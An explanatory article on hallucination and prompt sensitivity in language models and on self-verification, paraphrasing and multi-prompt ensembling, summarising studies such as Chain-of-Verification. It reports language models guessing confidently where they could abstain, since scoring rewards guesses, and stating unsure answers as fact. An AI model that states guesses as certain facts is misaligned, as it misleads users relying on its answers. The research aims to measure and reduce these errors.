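# Self-verification, paraphrasing and multi-prompt ensembling as ways to reduce hallucination and fragile predictions in language models

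## What are hallucinations and fragile predictions, and what do the three techniques do about them?

Self-verification, paraphrasing and multi-prompt ensembling are three ways to make a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer more reliably without giving it new information. They address two faults. The first is hallucination, in which the model states something false as fact. The second is prompt sensitivity, in which the answer changes when someone alters a question's wording, format or order without changing its meaning. A prediction that changes this easily is fragile. The two faults overlap only partly, because a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, and this explains much of what the techniques can and cannot do.

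### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response *r* to a prompt *c* is the product of the steps:

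P(*r* | *c*) = P(*t*₁ | *c*) × P(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × P(*t*₃ | *c*, *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

A model therefore assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Different responses, such as "1894" and "It opened in 1894", can give the same answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses that give each answer produces a distribution over answers.

Sampling means picking each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* before converting them to probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. Suppose three candidate years have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero,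 the chance of picking the most likely token approaches 1. Always picking that token is called greedy decoding.

A language model can give different answers to the same question for two reasons. Sampling repeatedly from the same distribution can produce different answers. Rewording the question also creates a different prompt with its own distribution, so the most likely answer may change. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but not the effect of wording.

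### Right or wrong, stable or unstable

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Early work on summarisation and translation used the word for text that was unfaithful to its source. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) apply it to fluent text that is factually inaccurate or lacks outside support. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) add the condition that the response must not express uncertainty. By their definition, "I'm not sure, but maybe 1887" is not a hallucination even if it is wrong. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Yet 23 of the 24 first authors they surveyed thought the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty (four said their own work had done so). The stricter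 definition is more useful because it covers only errors stated without a hedge that would prompt the reader to check.

An invented example shows how truth and stability come apart. Let the fictional Tarn Head lighthouse have opened in 1894, and put the question to four models in five wordings:

1. In what year did the Tarn Head lighthouse open?
2. When did Tarn Head lighthouse open?
3. The Tarn Head lighthouse opened in which year?
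4. Give the opening year of the Tarn Head lighthouse.
5. What year saw the opening of the lighthouse at Tarn Head?

| Answer to wording 1 | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and stable | 1894 | 1894 | 1894 | 1894 | 1894 |
| Right and unstable | 1894 | 1894 | 1887 | 1894 | 1901 |
| Wrong and unstable | 1887 | 1894 | 1894 | 1901 | 1894 |
| Wrong and stable | 1887 | 1887 | 1887 | 1887 | 1887 |

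Someone who does not know when the lighthouse opened can see from the answers alone that the middle two models are unreliable on this question. The top and bottom rows look alike to that person, because a model gives five identical answers whether its training has firmly fixed the right date or a wrong one.

An error is unstable if the wrong answer changes when someone resamples the answer or rewords the question, and persistent if the model repeats it across samples and rewordings. Real errors fall on a scale between the two. An error can only be called persistent for the wordings tried so far, because another wording might produce a different answer.

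When a model gives different answers to the same question, all of them may be wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials the model answered 2 or 3, never the correct answer, 1. The disagreement reveals these errors, but a vote among the answers would still have picked a wrong one.

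Researchers use the word "confabulation" in opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), who proposed detecting errors by semantic entropy, use it for an arbitrary error that changes from sample to sample. Semantic entropy measures how widely sampled answers are spread over different meanings. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that survives every rewording, and call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". The terms "unstable error" and "persistent error" avoid the clash, though they do not match Kim's pair exactly. For example, if no rewording ever produced Kalai's true birthday, Kim and colleagues would class the three wrong dates as a confabulation even though all three differ.

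### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues give what is now the main explanation of why a model produces a specific date when it could have answered "I don't know". The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In pretraining, a model learns to match the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with an easier-looking task, deciding whether a given statement is valid, on a test set that is half true statements and half random errors. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

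generation error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

Here |*V*| is the number of valid statements. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so that term is tiny. The last term, *δ*, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text at that one threshold, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also produce false ones.

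Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from its training text. The proof yields a rule of thumb for such facts: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once so far. Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. But such a program matches human text poorly, and pretraining rewards a close match.

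The other half of the account concerns post-training, in which developers turn the raw model into an assistant, and the tests they use to judge it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer), so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that answers with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should abstain unless it is more than 90% likely to be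 right.

The pretraining half is a theorem that rests on several assumptions, including that the training text is free of errors. The post-training half is an argument about incentives, which shows which policy scores best on existing tests but not how much of any released model's hallucination those tests have caused.

The account also fits unstable errors better than persistent ones. A model with no information about a date tends to spread its probability over many plausible dates, so its answers differ when the question is repeated, as they did for Kalai's birthday. Persistent errors more plausibly come from something that biases the model toward a particular wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues list two candidates: falsehoods repeated in the training text, such as common misconceptions, and models poorly suited to a task, such as a model that reads tokens rather than letters and has to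 count letters.

### How often current models are wrong

Hallucination rates on everyday questions are now low. About a year ago, OpenAI reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, according to the news site Aigazine, which cited the company's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release). The prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access marked the answers. The second figure is higher largely because one response contains many claims. The share of incorrect claims had risen from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 before falling to 0.8% for GPT-5.2.

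Results differ on harder questions. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to reproduce the flagged error. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these conversations are far higher than in ordinary use. The count of reproduced errors is the more relevant measurement here because it comes close to showing which errors persist from one model to the next.

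Recent language models still guess. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower, within the margin of error. A test that counts only right answers would rank Mythos 5.1 higher, which is the effect Kalai and colleagues describe. In July 2026 Anthropic also reported "a surprising number of cases" in which another of its models, Claude Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

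### The three families of technique

In self-verification, a model drafts an answer and is then prompted to judge the draft, estimate the chance that it is right, or answer separate questions about its claims. The hope is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a model that gives a wrong date in a long biography may still give the right date when asked only for that. If the model revises its answer without new information, the process is called intrinsic self-correction. If it first receives retrieved text, a tool's output or another model's answer, the check is external. Papers have reported both as self-correction, so the distinction is important when interpreting their results.

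Paraphrasing means rewording a question or instruction without changing its meaning, and the model often does this itself. A system can then answer the new wording instead of the original, which may have been unclear or triggered a wrong association, or it can answer several wordings and compare the results. The rewording must not add a hint. For example, adding "Victorian" to a question about when the lighthouse at Tarn Head opened narrows the answer to a few decades, so a better answer would show only that hints help.

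Ensembling combines several answers into one. Self-consistency samples several answers to a single prompt, typically with some reasoning before each, and keeps the most common answer. This averages out the randomness of sampling but not the effect of the prompt's wording. Multi-prompt ensembling asks the question with several different prompts (paraphrases, other instructions, other worked examples) and combines the answers by voting or by averaging their probabilities, so the final answer depends less on the quirks of any one prompt.

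Alansari and Luqman's survey places these methods in a wider field that also includes retrieving documents, training separate detectors and retraining the model. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model lacks, whereas checking an answer, rewording the question or sampling more answers draws on the same trained network as the original answer.

### Changing an answer, flagging it and withholding it

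All three families of techniques can be used to change an answer, flag it or withhold it, and a method may do one of these well and another badly. A vote changes the answer when it replaces 1887 with 1894. Flagging leaves the text alone and attaches a warning or a score. Withholding the answer is called abstention. On Kalai's birthday, a vote among the samples would have been useless, but flagging the disagreement or refusing to answer would have worked. Changing is the only one of the three that can turn a right answer into a wrong one, though withholding can also keep right answers from the user.

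Evaluations of flags often use two measurements, AUROC and calibration. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely stated or estimated confidence matches the actual share of right answers. Kalai and colleagues use the standard comparison with a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

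Suppose a model gives six answers, and we score each by the share of ten fresh samples that agree with it. The three right answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and the three wrong ones score 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in six pairs, the wrong answer scores higher in two, and one pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 6.5/9, or about 0.72. The tie and both losses involve the wrong answer that scored 1.0, a persistent error, and without it the AUROC would be 1.

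The same scores, read as probabilities, average 0.68, but only half of the answers are right, so the scores are overconfident. Halving every score would lower the average to 0.34 and leave the AUROC unchanged, because the answers would stay in the same order. Scoring every answer 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because identical scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones. A flag that only has to send the most doubtful answers to a human needs a good AUROC. A rule such as "withhold anything below 80%" also needs calibration, which chatbots may lack. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

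## How often does rewording a question change a model's answer?

Rewording questions barely changes a recent model's average test score, but it changes the answers to a sizeable minority of individual questions. Researchers took years to distinguish the two effects because most early studies measured only averages, and some scored answers in ways that exaggerated the changes.

### Large swings from small changes

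The first evidence came from few-shot prompts, which show the model several worked examples before the question. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the same examples could drop models such as GPT-3 from near the best published results to random guessing. An order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that other researchers found an effect of tens of percentage points on GPT-3.

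Formatting can matter as much as order. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the layout of few-shot prompts and found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 points between formats. The effect persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). How well a format worked with one model also only weakly predicted how well it worked with another, so testing every model with the same format may favour some of them by accident.

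Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used a language model to reword the instructions for 25 of their 39 tasks. They removed the faulty rewrites by hand and kept more than 175 per task on average. They tested 16 open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, including Flan-T5, Alpaca, Vicuna and Falcon, and ran a smaller test on OpenAI models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On each of 15 tasks, they found two valid wordings under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders.

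All three studies measured accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, proposed a measure that does not. They had models sort texts into classes under 30 versions of the same instruction, at temperature zero, and computed for each text *x*

*S*(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) ln *p*(*y* | *x*) / ln *C*,

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the share of versions under which the model chose class *y*, and *C* is the number of classes. *S* is 0 if every version gives the same class and 1 if the choices spread evenly over all of them. With six classes, 28 votes for one class and two for another give about 0.14. Llama 3 70B averaged 0.13 when sorting questions by what they ask about, and Mixtral averaged 0.22. Adding detail to the instructions sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. On a three-class task, descriptions of the classes cut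 Mixtral's average from 0.20 to 0.01, but on another task, judging whether one text follows from another, they raised Llama's from 0.16 to 0.21.

*ProSA* (2024) also scores each question separately, by how much the result differs between pairs of prompts. It tested eight open models, including Llama 3 and Qwen models, with 12 prompts and found an early sign that a model's average score can stay steady while its results on individual questions change.

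### How much came from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of this sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. They tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three closed ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all with greedy decoding. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks and three open-ended ones. GPT-4o wrote 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer.

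They then marked the answers in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the older method is likelihood scoring, which takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Those probabilities can be a poor guide to what the model would write, for example if a template leads it to open with a phrase before naming an option. For free answers, the older method extracts the answer by fixed rules and compares it with the reference, which can mark a correct synonym wrong. In the newer method, a second language model reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and judges whether the two answers match.

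On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent across templates, raising the average correlation between rankings from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results. On MATH, rule-based marking gave rankings as steady as the judge's, and there the marker first converts expressions to a standard form. The instability therefore comes from crude marking, and automatic rules can work if they recognise equivalent answers.

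This weakens part of the earlier evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues, for instance, scored their BIG-bench tasks by exact match, so some of the swings they found probably reflect answers in an unexpected form. But even with the judge, the rankings of the same four open models correlated at only 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answer was right under every template or wrong under every template, which they took as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. For the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. That share was 48% on GPQA Diamond and 14% even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average hardly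 changed.

An average can stay still while answers change because gains and losses cancel. Suppose that a new wording turns *g* wrong answers right, turns *l* right answers wrong and replaces *w* wrong answers with different wrong ones, out of *n* questions. Accuracy changes by (*g* − *l*)/*n*, but the share of answers that change is (*g* + *l* + *w*)/*n*. An invented test of ten multiple-choice questions shows the effect across three wordings:

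| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | B | D | A | C | A | B | D | C | A | B |
| Wording 1 | B | D | A | C | A | B | A | A | C | D |
| Wording 2 | B | D | A | C | D | A | D | C | C | D |
| Wording 3 | B | D | A | C | A | C | D | B | D | D |

The model scores 60% under every wording, but its answers to questions 5 to 9, half the test, change with the wording. Counting only the questions that switch between right and wrong gives four instead of five, because on question 9 the model moves from one wrong answer to another. It is right under all three wordings on only four questions, and it gives the same wrong answer to question 10 each time.

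Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, measured this on real tests. They ran 16 open models, released between 2021 and 2024 and ranging from 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks of factual accuracy. Their main measure, called ambiguity, is the share of questions whose answer changes with the prompt:

*α* = (1/*n*) Σₖ maxᵢ,ⱼ **1**[*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)) ≠ *G*(*p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ))].

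*G*(*p*ᵢ(*x*ₖ)) is the option that model *G* chooses for question *x*ₖ under prompt *p*ᵢ. The bracket is 1 if a pair of prompts leads to different choices and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 1 if any pair does. For the invented test above, *α* is 0.5.

On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, Llama2-13B-Chat averaged 34.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, but 60.5% of its answers changed. The newer Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but only 31% of its answers changed, a difference that comparing accuracy alone would miss.

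The prompts for Med-HALT differed only in the order of the answer options. For Wiki-FACTOR, an existing benchmark built from Wikipedia text, Ganesh and colleagues used true paraphrases, generated automatically, and 37% to 48% of answers changed, depending on the model. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, they shuffled the worked examples, and 14% to 23% changed. These figures are not directly comparable because Med-HALT had 20 prompts, Wiki-FACTOR ten and TruthfulQA 50. Ambiguity can only rise as prompts are added, since a question counts towards it if even one answer differs.

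Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each question, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. They call a question stable if this chance is at least 0.8. With 20 prompts, a question is still stable if two answers differ from the rest, but not if three do.

Errors on TruthfulQA were mostly persistent. For example, Llama3-8B-Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger, although Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Errors on Med-HALT were much more often unstable, especially on questions with numerical answers. When asked for the minimum number of lobes that form a permanent tooth, the same model answered one, two, three or four, depending on the prompt. On both benchmarks the models' accuracy was roughly 25% to 30%, but they were consistently right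 on only 15% to 20% of questions.

The same wrong answer can be stable in one model and change with the prompt in another. On a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct both wrongly chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, under the default prompt. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama3-8B's answer varied, but Llama3-8B-Instruct kept choosing tetracycline. A user who checked answers by shuffling the options would have reason to doubt Llama3-8B but would be falsely reassured about Llama3-8B-Instruct.

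### Detectors and retrieval

If some errors are stable, a detector that relies on a model's uncertainty should miss them. Ganesh and colleagues tested this with four scores. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer is under the model, per token, and entropy measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the options. The third score compares the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer. The fourth, a simple form of self-verification, is the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the statement is correct.

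For each model, they averaged each of the four scores separately for right and wrong answers, and again for stable and unstable ones. They then tested whether the averages differed systematically across the 16 models. Across three benchmarks, this made 12 comparisons of each kind. Stable and unstable answers differed significantly (at the 5% level) in 11 of the 12. Right and wrong answers differed significantly in six, none of them on TruthfulQA, where persistent errors dominate.

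Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness. That conclusion is too strong, since six of the 12 results were significant, but the scores did track consistency more reliably than correctness. The test compares averages, so it does not measure how well a score would sort individual answers, as an AUROC would. It also leaves out more advanced detectors.

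Retrieval, which gives the model a relevant document along with the question, reduced errors overall but was itself sensitive to rewording. Ganesh and colleagues used a search method that matches words, so a paraphrase could retrieve a different document. On Wiki-FACTOR with Llama3-8B-Instruct, paraphrasing changed the document for 27% of the questions the model consistently got right, 45% of those it consistently got wrong and 73% of those with unstable answers. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, paraphrasing changed the document for most questions in all three groups, so the link with unstable answers is much weaker there.

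Many persistent errors became unstable when retrieval was added. In one case, Llama3-8B-Instruct mostly gave 1992 as the year a bar owner retired. With retrieval, the model received a document with the right year, 1989, for some paraphrases but not others, and it corrected its answer when it did. The chance that two prompts led to the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45. This counts as a loss of consistency, but the user is better off because some wordings now get the right answer and the disagreement reveals the error.

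### How far the two sides conflict

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we consider average scores separately from individual answers. Hua and colleagues show that average scores and most rankings stay steady when answers are marked well. Ganesh and colleagues show how many individual answers change even when the averages stay steady. Both results appear in the marks that Hua and colleagues collected from people.

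The size of the second effect remains in dispute. Ganesh and colleagues identify a model's choice by perplexity, a form of the likelihood scoring that Hua and colleagues blame for exaggerated swings. Some of the 60% on Med-HALT might disappear if a judge read written answers instead. Such changes are unlikely to disappear entirely, because people marked the answers behind the 27% figure, and that figure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. The two figures also come from different models, questions and kinds of prompt change, so neither can be treated as a general rate.

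Averaging scores over a few prompt templates, with the answers marked carefully, is probably good enough for choosing between models. But a steady benchmark score is much less reassuring to someone asking a single question, because it does not show whether rewording that question would change the answer.

### Newer models

*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, all written by GPT-4o-mini. The models ran at temperature zero and could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Neither", which left no room for misreading their responses. On average, about 90% to 91% of the answers from DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the most common answer to the same question. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were somewhat less consistent.

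Raw agreement overstates the consistency of a model that nearly always gives the same reply. If a model answers "Yes" nine times out of ten regardless of the question, and "No" otherwise, two of its answers will match 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so an observed match of 88% would give (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Alhetelah and Ahmad compared answers to the original questions with answers to the paraphrases and found kappas of 0.64 to 0.67 for the three more consistent models and 0.31 for the other two.

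Some of the remaining changes may not be faults. One original question is whether higher education should come at no cost to students, and a paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. A person thinking of grants or cheap loans could consistently answer "No" to the first and "Yes" to the second. Only one of the two researchers checked the paraphrases. Because opinion questions have no right answers, the study measures stability, not hallucination.

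*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested the most recent models on easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It gave 18 models 544 prompts in families of four variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all variants in a family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

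Part of this drop would occur even if wording had no effect, because four independent tries at 97% accuracy would all succeed only 89% of the time. The variants also differ in objects and layout, and 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, so the result doesn't measure prompt sensitivity alone. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, which makes the set harder than a random sample of easy questions. Still, the five best models found a right answer at least once in every family, so almost all their failures were unstable errors on questions they were able to answer.

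### Why wording matters

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and transforms them layer by layer before it computes the probabilities of the next token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, trace the problem to what happens on the way. If *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning, and *y* is the right next token, then to a first approximation

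|log *P*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *P*(*y* | *h*₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log *P*(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖.

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves, and the second is the distance between the two states. If the product is tiny, the two prompts must give *y* nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 small models of up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the steepness fell from layer to layer, but the distance grew from near zero to about 70, so their product rose. An image classifier, by contrast, mostly moves pictures of the same kind closer together as it processes them. They argue that a language model doesn't group prompts with the same meaning in this way, so nothing forces their outputs to match. Within each model family, a higher bound went with a higher score on *ProSA*'s sensitivity measure.

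The argument is incomplete because a high upper bound allows a large difference in probability but does not guarantee one. The approximation is also most accurate when the two hidden states are close, and Liu and Chu find that they are not. Their comparison with the image classifier is uneven too. They scaled the classifier's vectors to length one, so no two could be more than 2 apart, but the distance of 70 in the language model shows that they did not scale its vectors in the same way. Some of the growth in distance may therefore reflect longer vectors. Their intervention provides better evidence. When they forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell consistently, although some fall was to be expected because this reduced the difference between the inputs to later layers.

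In Qwen1.5 4B, typos moved the hidden state further than stray spaces, capitals and punctuation did, and synonyms moved it less than either. Typos probably moved it more because a misspelt word breaks into different tokens. Reordering the words in a template had more effect than replacing one of them.

Rewording a question can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. *ProSA* links low confidence to high sensitivity, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a rewording multiplies the odds of the leading answer against its only rival by 0.6. A lead of 52% to 48% becomes a deficit of about 39% to 61%, so the answer flips. A lead of 95% to 5% shrinks only to about 92% to 8%. A confident answer can therefore stay the same under a rewording that would flip a close one, even when the confident answer is wrong.

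## Can a model correct a draft by answering questions about its own claims?

A model can correct some of its false claims by answering questions about them, provided that it gives a different answer when asked about the claim separately from the draft. The best-known method is Chain-of-Verification. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024) tested it on models from 2023, and it removed far more false claims than true ones. Results on newer models range from clear gains to clear losses.

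### From draft to revision

Chain-of-Verification uses the same model for four steps:

1. The model drafts a response in the usual way.
2. Given the question and the draft, it writes verification questions that test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. Given the draft, the questions and the answers, it writes a revised response.

In one example, a draft about the Mexican–American War dates the secession of Texas from Mexico to 1835. The model plans the question "When did Texas secede from Mexico?" and answers "1836", which conflicts with the draft. The model consults no search engine or other outside source, so the revision is intrinsic self-correction.

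Dhuliawala and colleagues compared four variants, which differ mainly in what the model sees during step 3:

- In the joint variant, one prompt covers both planning and answering, so the draft is in view throughout.
- In the two-step variant, a second prompt contains only the questions, and the model answers them all together.
- In the factored variant, each question gets its own prompt, so neither the draft nor the other answers can influence the result.
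- Factor-and-revise adds a prompt for each question that compares the draft with the new answer and looks for a conflict before the final revision.

Hiding the draft can help because models tend to repeat what is already in the prompt. The joint variant draws its answer *a* from P(*a* | question, draft), while the factored variant draws it from P(*a* | question). If the error in the draft came from chance or from the surrounding text, the factored variant may favour the right answer while the joint variant still favours the error. Hiding the draft does not help if the model's most likely answer to the question alone is the same error.

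A verification question can also repeat the draft's claim. For example, "Did Texas secede in 1835?" contains the claim it should test. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes/no questions on 55 list questions, measuring precision, the share of listed entries that are right. Open questions did better only when the model couldn't see the draft, with a precision of 0.22 against 0.19 for yes/no questions. When it could see the draft, both gave 0.15. These differences are small for 55 questions, but in individual examples ChatGPT also tended to agree with a yes/no question whether or not the stated fact was true.

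### A list of politicians born in Boston

Suppose someone asks a model for politicians born in Boston, and its draft lists five names. The birthplaces below are real, but the model's answers are invented.

| Name in the draft | True birthplace | Answer to "Where was he born?" | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Adams | Boston | Boston | Keeps a true entry |
| John Kerry | Aurora, Colorado | Aurora, Colorado | Removes a false entry |
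| Mitt Romney | Detroit | Detroit | Removes a false entry |
| John F. Kennedy | Brookline, Massachusetts | Boston | Keeps a false entry |
| Edward Kennedy | Boston | Brookline, Massachusetts | Removes a true entry |

Kerry and Romney both held office in Massachusetts, which could be enough to bring their names up in a list about Boston. Asking directly where either man was born removes that influence. John F. Kennedy stays on the list because the model gives the same false answer when asked directly. The check raises precision from two in five to one in two, but it removes one of the two true entries.

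The model can remove a false entry even if its direct answer is wrong. If it had placed Kerry's birth in Denver, it would still have removed his name. A false entry that the model has checked survives mainly when the model repeats its mistake. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested 81 wrong answers by Qwen2.5-7B to trivia questions that had persisted through a further turn of conversation. Asking the original question again in a fresh chat, much as the factored variant would, corrected none of them.

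### Results on the models of 2023

Dhuliawala and colleagues used Meta's Llama 65B with greedy decoding and a few worked examples in each prompt. They tested the model on 56 list questions such as "politicians born in Boston", 55 harder list questions such as "Name some endemic orchids of Vietnam", 418 factual questions with several short answers, and a set of biographies. They scored the short answers with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of the correct answers that the model gave). They scored the biographies with FActScore, the percentage of a text's facts that an automatic checker with access to retrieved documents finds supported.

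| Task and measure | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor-and-revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier lists, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Harder lists, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Short answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies, FActScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Biographies, facts per text | 16.6 | 12.8 | – | 11.7 | 12.3 |

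The variants that hide the draft beat the joint one on every task. The instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B Chat did worse than the plain Llama 65B draft throughout, and asking it to think step by step did not help. On biographies, factor-and-revise also beat ChatGPT (58.7) and the search-based service Perplexity (61.6), although Perplexity did better on people who have had little written about them.

The losses differed by task. On the easier lists, the two-step variant cut the wrong entries per question from 2.95 to 0.68 and the right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. It therefore kept 64% of the true entries and 23% of the false ones. If *π* is the precision of the draft, *k* the share of true entries kept and *m* the share of false entries kept, then

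precision after the check = *πk* / (*πk* + (1 − *π*)*m*),

which gives the reported 0.36. On a draft that was already 95% right, the same rates would raise precision to 98% and delete more than a third of the true entries. A better model would presumably keep more of them, but the sum shows why a check that suits a poor draft may not suit a good one.

The biographies lost less correct content. Multiplying the number of facts by FActScore suggests that factor-and-revise cut false facts per text from about 7.3 to 3.5, but true facts only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The factored variant without the explicit comparison kept about 7.5 true facts, so the comparison seems to have saved true claims as well as catching false ones. On the short-answer questions, precision and recall both rose, so there was no overall loss of correct answers.

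A precision score can also rise because a model says less. SelfCheckGPT, a rival method that removes sentences not supported by fresh samples, reached a FActScore of 76.5 at its strictest setting, but it left only three facts per biography.

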